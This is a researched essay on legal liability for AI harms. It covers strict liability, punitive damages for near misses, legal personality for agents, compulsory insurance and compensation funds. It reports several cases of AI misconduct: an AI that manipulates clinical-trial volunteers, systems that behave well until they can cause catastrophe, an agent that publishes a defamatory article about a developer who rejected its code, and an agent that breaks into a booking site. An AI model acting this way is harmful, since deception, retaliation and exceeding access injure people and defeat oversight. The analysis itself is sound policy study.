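Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to hack into a cryptocurrency wallet. Hardly anyone would want the developer to pay for the hack, but a general rule of strict liability would require it.

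Under the Restatement's test, an activity is abnormally dangerous only if the risk remains when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and a thief does not take reasonable care. American courts have used similar reasoning to protect gun sellers, because the danger comes from how buyers use the guns. The doctrine is therefore better suited to models that do harm by themselves than to models that criminals misuse.

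Some supporters of strict liability would apply it only to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. They would exclude sending emails efficiently, even though it helps fraudsters. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw this line. A model that can attack a power grid unaided is plainly dangerous, but he asks whether the same is true of one that finds flaws in sophisticated code, or only in simple code. Defenders need those abilities as much as attackers do.

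Courts draw lines of this sort for explosives and animals, and an imprecise line can still be useful. But such a line would leave most AI harm to other rules. Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, objects to strict liability for all AI because an AI-enabled treadmill doesn't pose the same risk as a demolition robot. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, also expect different harms to need different rules, with strict liability for some.

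The model bill is stricter about models whose weights the developer has published. The developer would be strictly liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe within five years of the release, including one caused by a version someone else modified. Users and firms that only build on a model would not be liable under the bill, though they could still be liable in negligence.

### Harm beyond any firm's assets

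The threat of damages stops deterring additional harm once the damage exceeds what a company owns. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, while the other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the developer has no financial reason to choose the safer release, since either disaster would bankrupt it. Under negligence, it does have a reason, because extra precautions might persuade a jury that it took reasonable care. That incentive is fragile, since it depends on a jury being willing to find a company not liable after it has just done $1 trillion of damage.

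Weil agrees that ordinary damages can't deal with such risks. He proposes charging developers for near misses. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and, when it can't find enough volunteers honestly, manipulates people into taking part. Some of them suffer severe side effects and sue. The harm is small enough to compensate, but it shows that the system will deceive people, which might have led to something far worse. The court would therefore add punitive damages for the larger risk the developer took.

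This works better the more near misses there are for each catastrophe. Suppose a developer can pay at most $10 billion at once. With 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could in principle cover a catastrophe of $10 trillion, but with only 10, they could cover one of $100 billion. The systems that worry people most, those cunning enough to behave well until they can do real damage, would produce hardly any near misses.

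Weil acknowledges another weakness in that companies might learn to prevent small, embarrassing incidents without making a catastrophe less likely. He would therefore make punitive damages depend heavily on how closely the two risks are linked. For example, a developer could stop its model from manipulating clinical trial volunteers by fixing its tendency to deceive, which would reduce both risks, or by banning it from running trials, which would reduce only the risk of small incidents.

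The proposal would also require a change in the law. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has held that they should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. If the volunteers lost $2 million, the limit would be about $18 million, far less than a $10 billion charge for catastrophic risk. The Court has also forbidden juries to punish a defendant for injuring people who are not in the case, and the victims of a catastrophe that never happened are even further removed. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) also proposes compulsory insurance and paying part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund.

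The model bill imposes no liability for near misses. It applies only once an AI model has caused a catastrophe, such as 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption to critical infrastructure. If a model killed 99 people and met none of the other thresholds, their families would have to rely on the existing rules. A company with $5 billion would pay the same for a $10 billion disaster as for a $1 trillion one. Ramakrishnan wants regulation as well as liability partly because of risks this large.

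## Legal personality, compulsory insurance and compensation funds

Even the strictest liability rule only gives a victim a judgment against somebody. The judgment is worthless if nobody can find that person, or if they have no money.

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the free graph-drawing software Matplotlib, rejected code from an AI agent named MJ Rathbun. The agent went through his past work and published an article accusing him of hypocrisy and selfishness. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reported that the agent was still running and nobody had claimed responsibility for it.

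The operator came forward mid-month, but only anonymously. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he said he had neither asked for the article nor read it before publication. He had given the agent its own accounts on an isolated machine and switched it between several companies' models so that no single company could see everything it did. He left it running for six days after the article appeared.

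If the article was false and damaging, existing law probably covers this conduct. The operator had told the agent to respond however it wanted, and a court might treat that as authorising what it published. Leaving the agent running afterwards looks much like Goldman's decision to let the fire burn itself out. But Shambaugh would need to find out who the operator is. An English judge can order a website to disclose what it knows about a wrongdoer, and American courts let a claimant sue "John Doe" and then demand records from companies that dealt with him. These procedures work only if someone has a record of the operator's real name, and a careful operator can avoid leaving one. Strict liability would not help, because it would only remove the need to prove carelessness, and Shambaugh would still not know whom to sue.

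Other victims can identify the operator but cannot collect all the damages they are owed. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) point out that people who misuse AI may be "effectively judgment-proof", meaning that no court can recover enough money from them. Their example is a terrorist group. A florist with $3,000 in savings is in much the same position if her AI agent costs a rival $20,000.

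### Agents that outlive their owners

An agent may also have no owner. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) imagines a program that compiles a newsletter from the web, emails it to subscribers and charges them for it. If the record of its ownership disappeared, the newsletter would keep coming out. Some owners might lose the record on purpose, since governments can't easily tax income whose owner they can't identify.

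Fagan's remedy comes from the old property rule that a thing without an owner belongs to whoever takes it first. If an untraceable agent runs on a cloud provider's servers, the first person to gain decrypted access and take custody would own it. If the agent were not worth owning, the government or a charity could pay a bounty for its capture.

Giving the agent a new owner would provide a defendant for any harm it caused later, but would do little for the people it had already harmed. If the new owner took on the old debts, hardly anyone would claim an agent that had victims, and if not, those victims would still have no one to sue. Offering new owners a bounty large enough to cover the debts would amount to setting up a compensation fund.

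### Making the system itself the defendant

Some lawyers and AI researchers would instead make the AI system a legal person, so that victims could sue it. Legislatures can define legal personality however they find useful. A company can own property and make contracts but can't marry or vote, and an AI system's rights could be narrower still.

Legal personality would help a victim only if the AI system were registered, so that the victim knew which of many identical copies to sue. The system would also need money or insurance, and someone to accept court papers and conduct its defence. If it could commit offences, courts would need a way to punish it. The Law Commission compares this with English companies, which get limited liability only by registering, naming their directors and the people with significant control, and filing annual accounts. It thinks AI systems with owners would probably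 need something similar.

The Commission says that granting AI systems legal personality could fill liability gaps, encourage innovation by separating developers from liability, and give the systems an incentive to develop safely. It also mentions two objections: developers might use AI systems as "liability shields", and letting the systems hold money would be complicated. A liability shield separates developers from liability, so the Commission counts the same effect as both a benefit and a drawback.

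Politicians have shown little enthusiasm for giving AI legal personality. The European Parliament raised the idea for robots in 2017, a group of experts replied in an open letter that it would be inappropriate, and nothing came of it. Idaho ruled out personhood for AI in 2022. Utah did so in 2024, in a law that, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, also denies personhood to the weather.

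### Arresting the ship

The best practical argument for personality concerns agents with no identifiable owner. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo and colleagues (2025) set aside whether AI systems are conscious and ask which rights and duties it would be useful to give them. They draw on maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim, because a ship can do enormous damage while its owner hides behind foreign shell companies. They suggest that a court could similarly seize an ownerless agent's money or "arrest" its software.

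They consider a simpler rule, that every AI system must have a human or corporate sponsor, and reject it because sponsors die or hide. By then people may depend on the system. Suppose traders rely on an AI system to settle their disputes, and it keeps running for years after its owner's death. Switching it off might do more harm than its occasional mistakes.

Alexander and colleagues draw a different lesson from maritime law. Naming a thing as the defendant, as in *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), lets a court decide who gets it when the owner is absent or unknown, without holding the thing responsible for anything. On that reasoning, a court could seize the money in an ownerless agent's account without making the agent a legal person. It could also appoint a human administrator for the traders' dispute system, much as it does for an insolvent company.

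A ship is also worth a lot of money, whereas MJ Rathbun consisted largely of a text file of instructions and access to other companies' models. Leibo and colleagues would therefore require some agents to hold assets. They cite the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner could give a slave to trade with and that capped the owner's liability. Their digital version would be registered capital or insurance. But if an agent with a £50,000 fund did £200,000 of damage and the owner's liability were capped at the fund, the victims would be £150,000 short.

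Sanctions are also easy to dodge. An agent that has lost its registration can copy itself and apply for new credentials, like a failed company that reopens under another name. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the companies providing the underlying models could check credentials and consult a list of sanctioned agents. That would catch many agents, but not those running on model weights that their operators had downloaded.

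### Persons with people behind them

Shruti Rajagopalan, whose argument appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, thinks legal personality is neither necessary nor sufficient. For two thousand years the law has recognised nonhuman persons, including Roman associations, companies, Hindu idols, Islamic endowments and rivers. All have acted through human officeholders whom the law can "locate, question, prosecute, and replace". In India, for instance, a Hindu deity can own land, but a human manager looks after the land and goes to court on the deity's behalf.

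An autonomous agent can reverse this arrangement by acting in the world with no identifiable human responsible for it. Rajagopalan tests agency law, product liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability, and finds that all fail when nobody can identify either the developer or the deployer. Declaring the agent a person would give the court a named defendant, but not "a representative, assets, or a mechanism for cessation".

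Rajagopalan would instead borrow from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones and lorries. The proposal has six layers: registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability over the system's life, and suspension. If the agent that cancelled the elderly man's boiler repair had been subject to all six, the booking site's log would have contained the agent's registration number, the register would have named the letting agency, and the agency would have been required to have the means to pay.

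Others have proposed parts of the same system. Werbach's *Agents, Inc* proposes registering agents, partly to ensure that funds are available when something goes wrong. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a scheme in which an agent with ambiguous ownership can't register. An agent that has lost its owner loses its authority when its credentials expire, and other participating systems then refuse to deal with it. This seems better than personhood for an orphaned agent, because it stops the agent before anyone has to sue it.

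MJ Rathbun's operator would presumably not have registered. A registration scheme would have affected him only if sites such as GitHub turned away unregistered agents and could tell an agent from a human volunteer.

In arguing for technical limits, Desai and Riedl also question the idea of punishing software at all. They warn that treating software like a human representative helps those who want to argue that it has become conscious. They make both points about agency law, but the points apply at least as strongly to legal personality.

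One possible answer, from Leibo and colleagues, is that an agent can learn from a penalty as corrective feedback. Somebody would have to retrain most current systems, though. An agent with an owner could be retrained, but then the victim could also sue the owner. An ownerless agent might have nobody to retrain it.

### A company with £1,000 in the bank

Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, argues for limited legal personality as a precaution. Nobody can be sure whether advanced AI systems will have interests that matter morally, and mistakes about this could be serious and irreversible. These systems might also do great harm to people without institutions to govern them. Brensing would have each AI system operate through a company with a defined purpose. A holding company under a human's control would keep a veto, the power to shut the system down, and formal liability.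 A pilot using EU limited companies is in development.

Uncertainty about a system's interests may be a reason to treat it decently, but it has little bearing on who should compensate its victims. For those victims, the important questions are how much money the AI company has and whether they can still sue anyone else.

Take the elderly man's £60,000 loss, and suppose that the agent had its own company. Suppose too that the law judged the agent's conduct as if a person had done it, so that the AI company was liable for breaking into the booking site. He would recover the following amounts:

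| Arrangement | If the software company was careless | If everyone was careful |
|---|---|---|
| No AI company, as now | £60,000 | Nothing |
| AI company with £1,000, and he can sue nobody else | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| AI company with £1,000, and the other firms stay liable | £60,000 | £1,000 |
| AI company with £100,000 of insurance, and the other firms stay liable | £60,000 | £60,000 |

If an AI company replaced the existing defendants, the claimant would lose £59,000 whenever the software company had been careless, which would widen the liability gap instead of closing it. Keeping the other firms liable avoids this, but when everyone was careful, he receives his full £60,000 only because of the insurance. A legislature could require the software company to buy insurance that pays out on the same terms without making the agent a legal person.

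Brensing answers the shield objection by saying that the holding company stays liable and that courts can look behind a corporate structure used to escape legal obligations. English courts rarely do this. Since *Prest v Petrodel* (2013), they have generally required that someone used the company to evade an existing obligation. A developer who puts an agent into a poorly funded company before the agent has hurt anyone has no existing obligation to its future victims. The statute would therefore need to make the holding company liable. Even then, the structure would not help with an agent like MJ Rathbun, whose operator would not have set up a holding company in his own name.

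### An insurer that pays first

Britain has already passed a law on compulsory insurance for self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victim for death, injury and most property damage. The victim doesn't have to show that anyone was careless or that the car was defective. After settling the claim, the insurer can recover the money from anyone else liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer.

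Suppose a self-driving car hits a cyclist, whose losses come to £200,000. If defective braking software caused the crash, the insurer pays her first and then tries to recover the money from the manufacturer. If nobody was at fault and the car wasn't defective, the insurer has no one to claim from, so it bears the cost and spreads it across its customers' premiums. In both cases the cyclist gets £200,000, or £150,000 if she was a quarter to blame because she had no lights.

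The Act also limits what insurers can refuse to cover. A policy may exclude an owner's own injuries if the accident happened because the owner failed to install an update they should have known was critical to safety. The insurer must still pay third parties injured by the car, though the policy may let the insurer recover the money from the owner.

This would be harder to do for AI agents. A car has a number plate, and the victim of a crash usually knows it happened. The Act also doesn't cover purely financial losses, which agents are quite likely to cause. A version for agents would have to specify which systems need cover, which losses count, and whether the developer or the operator buys the policy. It would also need insurers willing to sell one.

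### What insurers will cover

Henson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance*, proposes a new product, algorithmic injury insurance, to cover internet businesses whose algorithms cause mental, emotional and sometimes physical harm. Henson expects demand to grow as American courts let more of these claims proceed. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after attempting a "Blackout Challenge" that TikTok's algorithm had allegedly promoted to her. A federal appeals court held that the algorithm's recommendations were TikTok's own speech, so TikTok could not rely on the immunity that websites have for other people's content.

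Existing policies are poorly suited to such claims. Henson finds that general liability, professional and cyber policies typically exclude intentional misconduct, narrowly define the event that triggers cover, and don't cover mental and emotional harm. Insurers have also begun to exclude AI explicitly. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that remove generative AI from general liability cover.

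Henson's product would help a claimant who had won against a business that couldn't otherwise pay. But it is liability insurance, so it pays only when the business is liable, whereas under the 2018 Act the insurer pays even if nobody was at fault. It also wouldn't help people harmed by a business that chose not to buy it. A legislature that made such insurance compulsory would have to decide whether victims must prove fault, and would have to stop insurers from using policy exclusions to avoid paying them.

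Insurers have good reason to be cautious. Weil and colleagues note that many applications may depend on a few developers' models, so one model's failure could affect many applications at once. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance of a £100,000 loss in any year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, costing £10 million, and will hardly ever see more than 130. A premium of £1,000 per firm covers the average cost.

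Now suppose that all 10,000 firms use the same model, and each year there is a 1% chance of a faulty update that causes the loss at every firm. The average cost is still £10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and £1 billion in a bad one. It would need far more capital to survive a bad year, and would have to charge each firm more than £1,000 to pay for that capital. It could reduce the problem by insuring firms that use different models, as long as those models don't share a weakness.

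Weil and colleagues favour compulsory insurance for some uses of AI, partly because insurers can offer lower premiums to firms that meet safety standards. They accept that insurers may be unable to cover the failure of an AI system that controls critical infrastructure, which could cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Paying from a common fund

Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, propose guarantee schemes for AI that borrow from those in finance, such as the ones that repay savers when a bank fails. The AI industry would pay at least part of the cost. The schemes would compensate people who are unlikely to win in court because the harm was unforeseeable, or for whom a lawsuit would be too complex or expensive. Courts would still decide other claims. Erdélyi and Erdélyi prefer this to wide use of strict liability, which they think is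 unduly punitive and avoids the problem of fault rather than solving it.

Since 1988, the United States has had a fund for vaccine injuries, financed by a tax of 75 cents on each dose for every disease the vaccine prevents. Claimants don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. An official table lists injuries for each vaccine, and if one of them appears within a set time, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. It would be very hard to write such a table for AI agents because they can harm people in so many ways. Without one, the man with the broken boiler would still need evidence that an agent had cancelled his repair and that a clerk hadn't lost the booking.

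A fund can also weaken the incentive to be careful. Suppose 20 AI companies of equal size share its costs equally, and one of them could spend £5 million on a safeguard that would prevent £16 million of harm a year. The safeguard is worth having, but it would reduce the company's own levy by only £800,000 a year, and the other 19 companies would get the rest of the saving. If the company had to pay for all the harm its own systems caused, it would install the safeguard.

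The fund could therefore charge each company according to its record, or pay the victim and then sue whoever was at fault. Both methods require the fund to know whose system caused the harm, and some victims will turn to the fund because nobody knows. MJ Rathbun's operator had spread the agent's work across several companies' models, so it would have been hard to decide which company should pay more.

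In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau uses a levy on motor insurers to compensate the victims of uninsured and hit-and-run drivers. The victim of a hit-and-run generally still has to show that the missing driver was at fault. The Bureau therefore closes the recovery gap on the roads but not the no-fault gap. A fund for AI could close both only if its rules did not require proof of fault.

Some victims want more than money. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep the agent's account up as a public record. The apology he received was conditional and anonymous. A fund could have compensated him for any harm to his reputation, but it couldn't have made the operator explain in public why he left the agent running for six days.

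Since 1974, a public scheme in New Zealand has covered accidental injuries without proof of fault, and people generally can't sue for compensation for injuries it covers. An AI compensation fund could instead let victims keep the right to sue and require them to repay the fund if they win, so they could still ask a court to decide who was responsible.

### Which gaps each would close

The three approaches differ a good deal in what they can do for a victim:

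| | Legal personality | Insurance that pays first | Levy-financed fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attribution gap** | Only if the law also says what the system "knew" or "intended" | Closed for compensation, not for punishment | Closed for compensation, not for punishment |
| **No-fault gap** | Only if the system is strictly liable and has money | Closed | Closed, if the rules don't require fault |
| **Proof gap** | The victim needn't work out which firm was careless | The victim must only show that an insured system caused the harm | The victim must only show that an AI system caused the harm |
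| **Recovery gap** | Only if the system has money | Closed if someone bought cover and the victim can identify the system | Closed, up to what the fund holds |

Insurance and a fund would work better together than either would alone. If insurers paid the claims against insured operators, the fund would have to pay only when an operator was uninsured or couldn't be traced. Operators would then bear most of the cost, through premiums that reflect how risky their agents are. The fund's levy could be small, so its weaker incentives would matter less.

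Compulsory insurance or a compensation fund could repay investors who lost money because a company's AI system gave them false information, if it covered financial loss. The company might still escape conviction, because compensating the investors doesn't establish what anyone there knew.
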